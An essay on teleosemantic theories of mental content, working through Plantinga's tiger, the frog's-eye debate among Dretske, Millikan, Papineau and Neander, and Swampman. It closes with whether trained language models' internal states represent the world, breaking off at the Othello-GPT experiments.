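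Stich uses the case of Harry to challenge the obvious answer, that true beliefs are more useful. Harry correctly believed that his flight left at 7:45, caught it, and died when it crashed. If he had thought that it left at 8:45, he would have missed it and lived. Another pairing of beliefs with conditions could match the ordinary one except that it gives the belief we would call "my flight leaves at 8:45" the condition that the flight leaves at 7:45. That belief would then be TRUE*, so at least once, Harry would have been better off with a TRUE* belief than with a true one.

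Success semantics gives a partial answer. The ordinary pairing depends on what Harry's beliefs make him do, so it isn't arbitrary. The state we call "my flight leaves at 8:45" would send him to the airport in time for an 8:45 flight, and he would catch his plane if it left then. Harry wanted to reach his destination alive, and of the beliefs he acted on, only the belief that the plane would get him there was false. He would have got what he wanted if all of them had been true. If they were all TRUE*, he would miss his plane, and missing it was good for him only because it crashed.

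This gives people a reason to want a complete set of true beliefs, at least about what they are doing. But nobody has one, and for someone who already has some false beliefs, one more true belief can make things worse, as the correct departure time did for Harry. Ramsey claimed only that the effects of true beliefs are "more often satisfactory", and that claim needs evidence from experience. Success semantics can't supply that evidence. As *Practical Success and the Nature of Truth* points out, success semantics explains a belief's truth by the success of actions, not the other way round.

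Stich could also reinterpret desires along with beliefs, so that people with TRUE* beliefs always FULFIL* their desires, and then ask why we should care about fulfilling desires rather than FULFILLING* them. Whyte's theory of basic desires offers a reply, since fulfilment is what makes a desire go away and makes the agent act the same way again. But this reply depends on the theory, which has its own problems.

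### Plantinga's tiger

Alvin Plantinga accepts the ordinary notion of truth, but doubts that unguided evolution would have given us many true beliefs. Natural selection depends on how animals behave, and he argues that very different beliefs could produce the same behaviour. In *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993) he imagines Paul, a prehistoric man who survives an encounter with a tiger by running away. Paul may run because he thinks the tiger is dangerous. He may instead think it is a big friendly cat and want to stroke it, but believe that the best way to do so is to run away from it. Or he may want a tiger to eat him, but think this one unlikely to do it and run off to look for a better prospect.

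Plantinga concludes that if naturalism is true (roughly, there is no God or anything like God) and our minds evolved, the probability that our beliefs are mostly true is low, or at best unknown. He argues that anyone who accepts both naturalism and evolution therefore has a reason to distrust all her beliefs, including those two. In *Where the Conflict Really Lies* (2011), he calculates that if a person has 1,000 independent beliefs, each as likely to be false as true, the probability that at least three quarters of them are true is less than 10⁻⁵⁸.

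The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that a belief's content is independent of how well the resulting behaviour works, and success semantics gives a reason to reject that assumption. Paul's state makes him run, but it would also make him snatch up his child if he wanted the child to live, or lure an enemy towards the tiger if he wanted the enemy dead. These actions succeed if the tiger is dangerous, and a belief that it is a friendly cat doesn't explain them.

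Plantinga could explain each of them by adding a strange desire, but those desires need content too. If running away from the tiger ends Paul's desire and makes him more likely to run next time, then on Whyte's theory he wanted to get away from it, even if we say he wanted to stroke it. A wish to be eaten can't be a basic desire, because anyone who fulfilled it would die and couldn't learn from it.

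Creatures whose actions usually succeed therefore probably have many true beliefs about the things they deal with, but most of their beliefs need not be true. If one caterpillar in twenty is poisonous and the poison is deadly, a chicken may do well to believe that all of them are poisonous and avoid them, even though it is wrong about nineteen in twenty. Getting what one wants is also different from leaving descendants, which is what natural selection favours.

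The reply is also weakest for the beliefs that most interested Plantinga, naturalism and the theory of evolution. Few people's actions depend on either, so the case for them has to come from evidence. Plantinga would object that people assess that evidence with the faculties he has called into question, and success semantics doesn't fully answer him. At most, it gives reason to trust those faculties about simple things like tigers and biscuit tins, and people would have to check their more ambitious beliefs against their beliefs about such things.

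## What the frog's eye represents

A frog catches insects by sight and is easy to fool. Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues reported in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959) that frogs will starve surrounded by food if none of it moves, but will leap at a dangled bit of meat or any other small moving object. Philosophers usually imagine an air-gun pellet flying past a healthy frog, which snaps at it and gets nothing to eat.

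Some state of the frog's brain set off the snap, and whether the frog made a mistake depends on what that state represents. If it represents a fly, or food, it misrepresented the pellet. If it represents only something small, dark and moving, it was accurate, since the pellet was all three.

Whyte's success semantics is little help with the frog, because it defines truth conditions in terms of the fulfilment of desires, and a frog may not have desires. Teleosemantic theories appeal instead to functions, meaning the effects for which natural selection favoured a mechanism. The frog became their standard test case because its snapping looks simple, so if usefulness can determine what a state is about, it should do so in the frog's case.

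### What the cells respond to

Earlier researchers had studied the frog's eye with small spots of light. Lettvin and colleagues wanted to see how it responded to the things a frog would eat or run from. They placed a frog in front of the hollow side of an aluminium hemisphere, used magnets to move objects across the surface, and recorded from single fibres in the frog's optic nerve.

The researchers found four kinds of fibre. The kind that interests philosophers, which they called net convexity detectors, responded to objects with a curved or pointed outline up to about 3° across, slightly more than the width of a thumb at arm's length. A fibre of this kind also responded to a larger dark square if it moved past with a corner in front, but not with a straight edge in front. It did not respond when the researchers waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the eye. It responded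 strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the picture, but not when they fixed the object to the picture and moved the two together.

These fibres keep responding to a small object that has moved into view and stopped. A frog doesn't eat things that keep still, so "fly detectors" is a misleading name for the fibres, and whatever sets off the snap must depend on further processing. Philosophers often ignore this and write as if a single state responded to small, dark, moving things and made the frog snap. The simplification matters little until we ask which brain state they mean.

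### Dretske's indicators and the magnetic bacteria

Fred Dretske's theory begins with what a state indicates. In his strict sense, a state R indicates a condition C if and only if, in the local conditions,

P(C | R) = 1

A ringing doorbell indicates that somebody is at the door if only people ring doorbells in that neighbourhood. If squirrels started ringing them too, a ring would no longer indicate that a person was there. Dretske proposed that a state *represents* whatever it has the function of indicating. Since things can fail to perform their functions, a state can represent something that isn't there.

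If every small, dark, moving thing near the frog's ancestors had been food, the state would have indicated both food and small, dark, moving things, and selection could have favoured it for indicating either. But if some had been specks of dirt, the state would sometimes have occurred without food and so would not have strictly indicated it. Indicating food could not then be its function. Even the content *small, dark, moving thing* requires that the ancestors' eyes never misfired during selection. Fodor doubted that real detectors meet this strict condition often enough. Dretske sometimes seems to have wanted a looser condition, but under a looser one the state could again represent food.

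Dretske noticed a related problem in ocean bacteria that need to avoid oxygen. They contain tiny magnets, which pull them towards magnetic north and so down into sediment with little oxygen. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can draw them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. This looks like misrepresentation if the function of the magnets is to indicate where there is little oxygen. But their function might be only to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, in which case they misrepresented nothing.

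The bacteria can detect the sediment only by detecting the magnetic field, so selection for detecting one also favoured detecting the other. A second sense wouldn't remove the difficulty, because if the bacteria could also detect dim light, their state might represent *magnetic north or dim light*. Similarly, people detect a chair across the room by the light it reflects, but we can tell that they represent the chair rather than the light because they try to sit on it.

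In 1986 Dretske suggested that a creature represents the distant thing if it can keep learning new ways to detect it, because there is then no fixed list of nearer causes for its state to represent. The philosopher Barry Loewer replied that the list becomes complete when the creature dies and stops learning. The suggestion also implies that perceptual systems that work without learning can't misrepresent anything, which is hard to believe. Dretske later dropped learning as a requirement for having content at all, but he then had no explanation of how innate perception represents distant things.

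### Monkeys that call and monkeys that listen

Ruth Millikan and David Papineau look at what happens after a state occurs rather than at what causes it. They distinguish the producer of a representation, which makes it, from the consumer, which uses it to guide behaviour. The two can be different animals. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, it is the producer, and the beavers that dive for cover are the consumers.

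Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, uses the alarm calls of vervet monkeys in Kenya. Field researchers reported in 1980 that vervets have one call for leopards, another for eagles and another for snakes. The monkeys that hear them run into trees, look up or look down. Looking up is the right thing to do if there is an eagle about, so on Papineau's theory the second call means *eagle*. It would still mean this if low-flying aeroplanes and fast-moving clouds usually caused it. (Whether it is worth having an alarm that is usually false is a separate matter.)

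The general rule is close to Ramsey's treatment of the chicken. If a consumer responds to a state R with behaviour B, and the consumer's biological purpose is to bring about a result E, then R represents the condition that ensures that B will bring about E.

Whyte required that an action fulfil a desire, whereas Papineau requires that it achieve a biological purpose. His rule also deals with luck. A thirsty monkey sets off for a stream that has dried up and finds a pool on the way. It gets its drink, but its belief is still false because it has not served its specific purpose, which was to guide the monkey to water *in the stream*. The lost man's belief in a house would likewise be false if he found only hunters.

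### What fed the frog

The producer and the consumer are both inside the frog. The producer is part of the visual system, and the consumer is the system that aims and shoots out the tongue.

Millikan asks what was true when ancestral consumers, the systems that used the state, helped to preserve systems of their kind. Snapping helped frogs only when there was food where they snapped, so she concludes that the state represents frog food at that place. The content would be the same even if most snaps had missed, as long as food was there often enough for selection to favour snapping. Her account therefore avoids Dretske's requirement that the state never occur without the thing it represents.

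It also seems to solve the problem of the bacteria, since magnetic north is useful to them only as the direction of sediment with little oxygen. One might object that the frog also needed light to bounce off the fly in order to see it. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, replies for Millikan that we should take the state's occurrence as given and ask what else had to be true for the snap to succeed. Light mattered only because it produced the state. Gravity and oxygen were necessary too, but they aren't part of the content because they are there whichever state the frog is in, whereas the location of the food varies from one state to another.

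Other conditions are harder to exclude. An infected fly might have killed the frog, and so might a nearby crow. If the content includes everything that had to be right for the frog to survive and be fed, it becomes something like *food that is not infected, with no crow about*. Neander makes the same complaint using the example of male hoverflies, which chase females. A male leaves descendants only if the female he catches is fertile and survives to lay eggs, but it would be odd to conclude that he misrepresents her if a bat is about to eat her.

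Millikan replied that a state's content must be something its producer can detect. This would exclude the bat. But the philosopher Manolo Martínez argues that producers can generally detect these very specific conditions too, in the sense of "detect" that Millikan needs.

Papineau avoids some of these conditions by asking what the tongue-snapping system does on its own. Catching an insect leads to swallowing and digesting it, and eventually perhaps to more frogs. But the snapping system has not malfunctioned if the frog's stomach fails to digest the insect, just as the heart has not malfunctioned if the lungs fail to put oxygen into the blood. The specific function of the snapping system is to catch flying insects, so the state represents a flying insect. In 2003 Papineau had argued that the state had no determinate content, because one could equally well treat it as part of a larger system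 for filling the stomach or getting nutrients into the blood. He changed his mind after applying Neander's idea of specific functions.

Papineau's solution depends on how finely one describes the job. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, asks why the job isn't to catch flying insects *that are not poisonous*. The frog has no other system for avoiding poisonous insects, so Papineau can't assign that task to another organ as he does with digestion.

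### Neander and the healthy frog

Neander holds that what a state represents depends on the system that produces it. In her view, a perceptual system has the function of responding to certain things by going into certain states, and each state represents what the system is supposed to respond to with that state. The frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement. It has never responded to nutritional value, so selection could not have favoured it for doing so. The state therefore represents a small, dark, moving thing, or something close to that.

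Light and patterns in the retina also cause the state. Neander excludes them by pointing out that selection favoured responding to the light *as a means* of responding to the object, not the other way round. Bergman reports that many of her critics think this argument fails.

Neander's strongest argument is that a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet is working exactly as it should, so it seems strange to say that its perception has gone wrong. People often make mistakes without any malfunction, but Neander thinks this is because they learn and draw inferences, and a sound method of inference can lead to a false conclusion. The frog's snap is built in. Papineau thinks a state can fail to perform its function without any fault in the animal. He seems right about functions generally, since most healthy sperm never fertilize an egg. This removes an objection to his answer but doesn't show that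 Neander's is wrong.

The theories disagree about only some snaps. In the last column of the table, the frog has brain damage and tries to catch an experimenter's hand, as such frogs sometimes do.

| Theory | Content of the state | Is it wrong about a pellet? | About an insect that is not food? | About a hand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | Small, dark, moving thing, or food if the two always went together | Unsettled if they always went together, otherwise no | Unsettled if they always went together, otherwise no | Yes |
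| Millikan | Frog food | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Papineau | Flying insect | Yes | No | Yes |
| Neander | Small, dark, moving thing | No | No | Yes |

### Several descriptions of one history

Fodor argued that a history of selection could never settle this disagreement. Suppose that all the small, dark, moving things around ancestral frogs were flies. A frog that snapped at flies and a frog that snapped at small, dark, moving things would then have snapped at the same things and eaten the same meals.

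The usual reply to Fodor's general claim is that two things can always go together without selection favouring both, as with the heart's pumping and its thumping. This is a good reply, but it doesn't settle what the frog represents, because the fly's appearance and its nutritional value both helped to feed the frog, the first by making it snap and the second by making snapping worthwhile. Neander compares this to a gene that changed the haemoglobin of antelopes so that they took up more oxygen, could move to higher ground and found richer pasture there. Selection favoured the gene for all of these effects, since each was a means to the next.

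As Bergman puts it, the frog tracks small, dark, moving things in order to track flies, and tracks flies in order to track food. Neander uses "high church" for theories that say the frog represents food or something close to it, and "low church" for theories like her own, which say it represents something closer to the small, dark, moving things.

Imagine that a frog's state occurs 100 times, always because of a small, dark, moving thing. On 70 occasions this is food worth 10 units of fitness, and on the other 30 it is grit worth nothing. The two contents then compare as follows:

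Small, dark, moving thing: true 100 times out of 100, average value when true 7  
Frog food: true 70 times out of 100, average value when true 10

The first makes the state more reliable and the second makes its truth more valuable. Martínez pointed out that choosing between high and low contents involves this trade-off. The frog's history doesn't favour reliability over value, because the 100 snaps are the same whichever content we choose.

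Artiga distinguishes this problem from that of the bacteria. The magnetic field and the sediment are separate things along one causal path, and we can tell which of them matters by looking at the consumer. But being small, being an insect and being nutritious are all properties of the same fly. The same question would arise with a more accurate hunter. Dragonflies, which have neurons that respond to small moving targets and send the insect after them, catch their prey in about 95% of attempts. Even if dragonflies never missed, their prey would still have several properties that helped to make the catch worthwhile.

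Nicholas Agar proposes combining the properties, so that the frog represents small, dark, moving food. Artiga thinks this replaces one problem with another. If every property that mattered is part of the content, the state also has to represent the fly as free of poison and good for the frog's fitness, and no scientist describes frogs that way.

### The kimus and the red flag

Paul Pietroski invented creatures called kimus to show that benefit can be a poor guide to content. Kimus are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a mechanism that responds to red. These mutants enjoy the resulting state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see something red, such as the sunrise. The kimus' only predators, the snorfs, hunt in the valley at dawn. The kimus that climb therefore survive, and the mutation spreads.

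Pietroski thinks it obvious that these kimus see red and like it. But seeing red helped their ancestors only because it took them away from snorfs. On Millikan's theory, the state a kimu is in when it sees red therefore represents a place with no snorfs, and nothing in its brain represents red. Pietroski imagines a red flag planted in a crowd of snorfs. The kimus will walk eagerly towards it. They may never have seen a snorf, and may not be able to recognise one.

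Millikan accepts the conclusion. She thinks we have to distinguish what causes a state from what it represents, because otherwise a tortoise, which can't see that a leaf is nutritious, could never represent it as food. Neander's theory gives the answer Pietroski wanted, because the mechanism responds to red and has never responded to the absence of snorfs.

Papineau's reply is the most helpful, because he asks what else the kimus use the state for. If it only sends them uphill, away from snorfs, he sees nothing very wrong with saying that it represents safety. He suspects that Pietroski's readers imagine a general sense of colour, which a kimu could also use to find apples or avoid blood. A state with so many uses probably would represent red, because red is what the different actions need to succeed.

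This is how Mara's beliefs about the biscuit tin got their separate contents, and it suggests why the frog's case is so difficult. The only thing the frog does with its state is snap, so we have no other uses of that state to compare.

### Ewert's toads

The neuroethologist Jörg-Peter Ewert used moving stripes to study how toads, which hunt much as frogs do, recognise prey. A toad will turn towards a stripe of fixed width, whatever its length, if the stripe moves lengthwise, as a worm does. It is much less attracted to the same stripe moving at right angles to its length, which Ewert called anti-worm-like.

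The cells that connect the toad's eye to its brain don't distinguish the stripes as the toad's behaviour does. The T5.2 cells, further in, match the behaviour much better. *Seeing Past Causes* (Collier 2018) describes the circuit that Ewert worked out. One set of cells excites the T5.2 cells and another inhibits them, and the balance makes the T5.2 cells fire for worm-like movement. Their firing leads the toad to turn towards the object. This firing is the best candidate for a representation of prey, if anything in the toad represents prey.

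The T5.2 cells also fire at a red earthworm that tastes bad to toads but is fairly harmless, and toads try to catch it. The cells don't fire at prey that doesn't look like a moving worm. Neander concludes that the firing represents a moving, worm-like thing at a certain place. She argues that vision scientists want to explain how the brain processes what the eye receives, and that *worm-like* describes what the circuit picks out far better than *toad food* does.

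In *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science*, Egan thinks this ought to end the argument among teleosemanticists about which content is correct. But she denies that it supports teleosemantics. To explain how toads recognise prey, scientists found the right cells and measured what makes them fire. They didn't need to know why selection had favoured the cells, and could work out their function only after taking those measurements. Egan also thinks calling the firing a representation adds only a convenient label to the explanation.

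Egan is probably right about the order in which scientists make these discoveries. But a list of what makes the cells fire doesn't show which firings are errors. An experimenter can make T5.2 cells fire with an electrode, and the list would include the electrode alongside the worm. To call a firing wrong, we need a standard for what the cells are supposed to respond to, and selection provides one. Egan can reply that a scientist who only wants to explain the circuit doesn't need to call any firing wrong. That would leave the original question about the pellet unanswered, though she might accept that.

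In *How Frogs See the World* (2012), Schulte had already proposed settling the question by an empirical test instead of intuition. A theory passes if the contents it assigns fit the best scientific explanations of the animal's behavior. He argues that Millikan's theory fails for the frog because the content it assigns includes being food but leaves out being small, dark and moving.

The test is clearly better than asking what seems natural to say about frogs, but its result depends on what one wants to explain. Collier also judges contents by how well they explain, and concludes that the toad's state has two contents. *Worm-like* explains how the circuit works, and *prey* explains why it makes sense for the toad to turn and snap. To support *prey*, he points out that Ewert himself writes of prey detection as well as shapes. Withrington (2024) also connects content with behaviour in *Frogs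 recognize prey*, whose subtitle describes the approach as a "causal-behavioral" teleosemantics.

On Collier's account, a toad that turns towards the red earthworm correctly represents it as worm-like but wrongly represents it as prey. This is a reasonable description, but it gives up the idea that the firing has a single truth condition.

### Whether there has to be one answer

Even when philosophers know all the relevant facts about frogs, they disagree about what the frog's eye represents and how to work that out. Bergman thinks the best explanation is that the content is indeterminate, so there is no single right answer to find.

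Disagreement alone is weak evidence for this, since philosophers disagree about plenty of questions that have answers. But in this case we can also explain why they disagree. The history of selection includes both the fly's appearance and its food value, and each theory adds a rule for choosing between them. Neander's rule depends on what the visual system can respond to, and Papineau's depends on how we divide the frog into working parts. These may be good rules for particular scientific purposes, but the benefit of snapping doesn't determine which of them we should adopt.

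To make indeterminacy seem less alarming, Bergman compared it with vagueness. There may be no fact about exactly how many hairs a bald man can have, but "bald" still means something. In *Living with semantic indeterminacy* (Bergman, 2024), he decided that vagueness is probably a different phenomenon. He still defends indeterminacy, and points out that it doesn't let a state represent just anything.

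On every theory in the table, a healthy frog's state is still accurate when it snaps at an edible fly, and a damaged frog's state is still wrong when it goes for a hand. The pellet case falls in between. The frog failed to get food but succeeded in finding something small, dark and moving. Once we know both of these things, it is hard to see what else there is to discover, so perhaps there is no further fact about whether the frog was mistaken.

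So for a state with only one use, usefulness seems to fix a range of truth conditions rather than just one. This still improves on the crude causal theory, under which even the hand couldn't count as a mistake.

Artiga warns that if the frog's state has no determinate content, the same may be true of some states in human brains that people are never aware of. Cognitive scientists usually assign definite contents to such states, which include those that help to detect edges early in vision. Papineau would say that other systems in the brain use the edge-detecting states as signs of edges when building up representations of whole objects. This may narrow the possible contents considerably, but showing that only one remains would take a detailed study of each system.

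### From snapping to believing

The same indeterminacy would be much worse in human beliefs. Someone who thinks there is a fly on the table is thinking of a fly, not just of a small, dark, moving thing. Bergman argues that beliefs escape the problem because people draw inferences with them. The person may infer that the fly has six legs and could land on the cheese, and will conclude that the belief was wrong if the thing turns out to be a pellet. The frog's state leads only to a snap, so nothing in the frog corresponds to this change of mind.

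Inference can also distinguish thoughts that no history of selection could. Every closed figure with three straight sides has three angles, so selection could hardly favour detecting three-sided figures over three-angled ones. But a person can count a figure's sides without thinking about its angles. Fodor used such pairs of thoughts to argue against teleosemantics. One reply is that the two thoughts are about the same property and differ only in how they present it. Another is that they contain different concepts, one of sides and one of angles.

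Both answers rely on thoughts having parts. So does the appeal to inference, because the woman's conclusions help make her thought one about a fly only if *legs* and *cheese* already have contents of their own. Philosophers who hope to build complex concepts out of simple perceptual ones haven't agreed on how to do it. Neander's theory is especially limited here because it applies to perception, and a thought about tomorrow can't be a response to something that hasn't happened yet.

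Papineau's earlier work begins with whole beliefs and desires. In his account, the object of a desire is the effect that selection favoured the desire for producing. Beliefs then get their truth conditions much as they do in success semantics. This avoids the circle that troubled Whyte, because a desire gets its content from its history rather than from beliefs.

People don't always want what selection favoured. They may want sex without wanting children, although selection favoured the desire for sex because it led to children. They also want things that nobody has wanted before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who wants to dance round a magnolia tree on a starry night, wearing carrots for horns. No ancestor benefited from wanting that, so on Papineau's theory the desire would at first have no content. He can reply that it is made up of concepts that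 got their contents from older desires. If so, selection need not have favoured the whole thought, but it must still have given content to the parts.

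## Swampman, the language model and the need for a history of selection

The teleosemantic theories about the frog all rely on its ancestors. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a creature with no ancestors. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It destroys his body and, by chance, turns the tree into a molecule-for-molecule copy of him. The copy, Swampman, leaves the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends, moves into his house and apparently writes philosophy.

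Suppose Swampman gets hungry and opens a blue tin in Davidson's kitchen. If content comes from past selection, he doesn't believe there are biscuits in it. Neither evolution nor learning has ever favoured any of his brain states, so none of them represents anything and he has no thoughts. That is hard to accept, since Davidson's closest friends couldn't tell the two apart.

Davidson agreed that Swampman had no thoughts, but he based this on learning rather than evolution. He held that people can mean *house* by "house" only if they learned the word in suitable circumstances, and Swampman has never learned anything.

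On Whyte's success semantics, Swampman would have thoughts from the start, because their content depends only on what his states would make him do and when that would succeed. But the repair that uses evolutionary history to determine which circumstances are normal for success can't apply to Swampman, because he has no evolutionary history.

### Accepting that he has no thoughts

Millikan accepts the result. In 1984, before Davidson's example appeared, she described a similar accidental double and said that it would have no beliefs, hopes or fears. She added that it would have no heart or eyes either. Something in its chest would pump blood, but pumping blood would not be its purpose.

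This is consistent, but it has a drawback. We could predict everything Swampman does in the kitchen by treating him as someone who believes there are biscuits in the tin. If the belief explains why Davidson opens the tin, it seems odd that the same movement in a physically identical man needs a different explanation.

Millikan's defenders can reply that the physical state of the brain explains the movement in both men, and that history explains why that state matches what is in the kitchen. Davidson's matches because he bought the biscuits and put them there, while Swampman's matches by an enormous coincidence. This difference is real, but it might show only that Swampman's beliefs are true by luck, not that he has no beliefs.

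### The swamp cow and the liquid that isn't water

In 1996 Neander replied with a swamp cow, an accidental copy of an ordinary one. It gives milk and would seem normal to any farmer. But biologists classify animals by descent, so it isn't a cow. If we first thought it was, then our first impressions of accidental copies are a poor guide to scientific categories.

Not every category works like this, though. If lightning produced an exact copy of a lump of gold, the copy would be gold. So we need to know whether *belief* is more like *cow* or more like *gold*.

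One reason to think it is like *cow* is that errors and defects seem to depend on history. Suppose Davidson had been colour-blind. Swampman would then confuse the same reds and greens, and we would want to call his eyes defective. But nothing about his present body makes this a fault rather than just the way his eyes work. We call it a fault because we think of him as a human being, which by descent he isn't. On the other hand, if Swampman found buttons in the tin, he would look surprised and go on searching. This seems to show, without any appeal to his ancestry, that he had made a mistake.

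Papineau argued in 2001 that teleosemanticists needn't worry about Swampman, because he offers teleosemantics as a discovery about what beliefs are, not as an analysis of what people mean by "belief". In actual creatures, the states that guide behaviour as beliefs do are products of selection. On his view, imagining Swampman doesn't refute teleosemantics, just as chemists' discovery that water is H₂O isn't refuted by imagining a clear, drinkable liquid made of something else.

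Papineau's reply is the best because it explains how the theory could be true even though Swampman seems to have thoughts. But it needs evidence that selection matters to belief as chemical structure matters to water. Water's structure explains why it boils and dissolves salt. A history of selection explains why an animal's states tend to fit its surroundings, but the animal's present brain explains what it does next. The reply also protects the theory only from imaginary cases. If we met real things that had no history of selection but behaved as though they had beliefs, they would be a serious problem for the theory.

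### Functions without a past

Another option is to define functions without appealing to history. John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter proposed in 1987 that a trait's function is an effect it is disposed to have that would help the creature survive in its natural habitat. On this account, Swampman's heart has the function of pumping blood from the moment lightning creates him, and a state of his brain could have the function of guiding him to food.

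Malfunction is the difficulty here, as it was for Cummins's account, because a heart too diseased to pump has no disposition to pump. Assigning a diseased heart the function that hearts of its type usually have doesn't work for Swampman's heart, because he is the only one of his kind. His natural habitat is also unclear. If it is wherever he can survive, almost any effect that keeps him alive could count as a function.

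The philosopher Nicholas Shea still requires a history, but a much shorter one. On his view, as Landau and Keren (2026) explain in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, a newly formed Swampman has no settled content, but he acquires some as he deals with his surroundings, learns from feedback and settles into ways of acting that work. Suppose he finds biscuits in a blue tin on Monday and goes back to it on Tuesday because that worked. By Tuesday, the state that leads him to the tin has a short history of success.

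Shea's position makes the result much easier to accept, since Swampman may have thoughts about the kitchen after only an afternoon. His thoughts about Paris would take longer, and some of his apparent childhood memories may never gain content because they may never guide him to anything. The position also allows things that learn but never evolved to have content.

### As if something had fitted him to the world

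A defender of history might also say that Swampman looks *as if* he had been optimised to match the world. His brain contains what looks like a detailed map of Davidson's town, and the map is accurate. The simplest way to describe such a complicated pattern is to treat it as though something had adjusted it to fit the town. On this proposal, we can describe his thoughts by what they seem optimised to match, although nothing ever optimised them.

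One objection is that a cloud could by chance look exactly like a map of Wales and still be just a cloud. The defender can answer that Swampman, unlike the cloud, corrects his map, so it would keep matching the town if the town changed. If he sees someone move the biscuit tin to the garage, he will go to the garage the next time he wants a biscuit.

This answer is a good one, but it relies on what Swampman is actually disposed to do, and no longer on the "as if" description. That description also makes errors too easy to explain away. Suppose Davidson wrongly thought that the library was on Elm Street. Swampman's map contains the same mistake, unless we say that it is as if optimised for a slightly different town, in which the library *is* on Elm Street, and which it would match perfectly. To rule this out, we have to say that his map is about the real town, and we can't base that on which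 town it matches best. His dispositions help here too, because he would correct the map after a walk down Elm Street. They help less with an apparent memory of breakfast. Davidson ate the breakfast, and nothing Swampman does now will settle whether the memory is a true one about Davidson or a false one about himself.

### How training sets the weights

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are real systems that never evolved, but they do have a history, because training made them what they are. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe how they work. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A series of layers then changes the vectors, mixing in information from earlier tokens. Finally, the model gives every possible next token a probability.

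The layers' behavior depends on billions of stored numbers, called weights. As the model processes a text, it produces temporary patterns of numbers, called activations. Activations are the best candidates for representations because they change with the text, as a frog's brain states change with what passes in front of it.

The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. The training program shows the model the beginning of an existing text, such as "Paris is the capital of", and checks what probability it gave to the word that actually came next. If "France" got a probability of 0.2, the error, or loss, is:

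loss = −ln(0.2) ≈ 1.61

The loss would be 0 if the model had given "France" a probability of 1. For each weight, the training program calculates the slope, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight were slightly larger. It then moves the weight in the opposite direction:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope)

If a weight is 0.50, its slope is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the new weight is 0.48 and the loss falls by about 0.04, which raises the probability of "France" from 20% to nearly 21%. The program adjusts all the weights together in this way, then repeats the process on more text an enormous number of times. Engineers call this method "gradient descent" and this first stage of training "pre-training".

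### Whether training is selection

In natural selection, mutations arise whether or not they are useful, and the useful ones spread because the organisms carrying them leave more descendants. Gradient descent calculates which change will help and makes it, rather than trying random changes and discarding the bad ones. It also usually works on a single network, which has no rivals to outcompete.

The lack of randomness seems unimportant. Suppose mutations affecting the heart had tended to make it pump better. Hearts would have improved faster, but they would still exist because they pump blood, and pumping would still be their function. On the selected-effect account, a trait has a function if it exists because of what earlier versions of it did.

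Training can meet this condition. The slope for a connection depends on what that connection currently contributes to the prediction. If a weak connection helps, the program strengthens it, so the stronger connection exists partly because of what the weaker one did. Many training programs also shrink every weight a little at each step, so connections that contribute nothing shrink toward zero.

The lack of rivals is a more serious problem. If Garson is right that selection has to take place within a population, a single network may not undergo selection. One could treat the connections within the network as the population, but they don't reproduce, and strengthening one needn't weaken another. So training probably gives a network's states functions on broader accounts of selection, which accept learning as a source of functions, but probably not on stricter ones. Goldstein and Levinstein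 take the broader view.

Swampman has a language-model version. Suppose a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of a trained model. The result would answer every question as the trained model does, but on a historical theory its states would represent nothing. If an engineer instead copied the trained model's file to another computer, the copy would inherit a history, much as a child does. The two files would contain the same numbers, yet the historical theory implies that only one of them holds a model with states about Paris. This is difficult to believe, and Swampman raises the same difficulty.

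### Text, or what the text is about

Even if training gives inner states functions, their function may be to track text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this worry in 2020 with two castaways on neighbouring islands who telegraph each other through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers the castaways itself. It may reply sensibly about coconuts, but it has never come across one and knows only the signals.

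In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether a language model's vectors can be about anything besides text, apart from what people read into them. The published version (2026) sets two conditions for this. A state must carry information about something in the world, and it must have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information.

They think the first condition is easy to meet. People who write about coconuts have usually seen some, so patterns in their writing carry information about coconuts. The link is indirect, but so are many human links to the world. Most people know of enriched uranium only from what others say or write, yet they can still have thoughts about it.

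The second condition brings back the problem of the frog, on which Neander and Millikan gave different answers. In pre-training, the model responds to text and is rewarded for predicting more text. Its states therefore seem to be about text, whether we look at what the system responds to, as Neander does, or at what made the response successful, as Millikan does. Representing the world is at most an intermediate step in predicting text.

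A case where writers are wrong makes this clearer. Suppose 100 texts contain a sentence about the capital of Australia. In 70 of them the writer correctly puts Canberra and in 30 the writer puts Sydney, with nothing earlier in the text to show which is coming. Compare a model that is nearly certain of the truth with one that matches the writers:

Canberra 0.99, Sydney 0.01: average loss 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 4.61 ≈ 1.39  
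Canberra 0.70, Sydney 0.30: average loss 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 1.20 ≈ 0.61

Training favours the second model. When the text and the world disagree, pre-training rewards agreement with the text.

Some of a language model's inner states may still have the function of tracking the world. If earlier sentences suggest that the writer is a geographer, information about a country's real capital helps to predict the next word. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that tracking a fact takes fewer weights than memorising all the sentences that express it, because there are many more ways to describe facts than there are facts. Training therefore tends to favour states that track the facts behind the text.

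If tracking the world is a means of predicting text, training could favour a state for doing both, just as selection favoured the gene in Neander's antelopes for each of its effects. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider this part of their argument tentative and expect it to work only in limited domains, such as board games.

### The Othello experiments

The best-known evidence comes from Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over each other's discs by trapping them in a line. In 2022 Li and colleagues trained a small model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3". They gave it no information about the board or the rules. It learned to give high probability to legal moves, even though there are far too many possible games to memorise.

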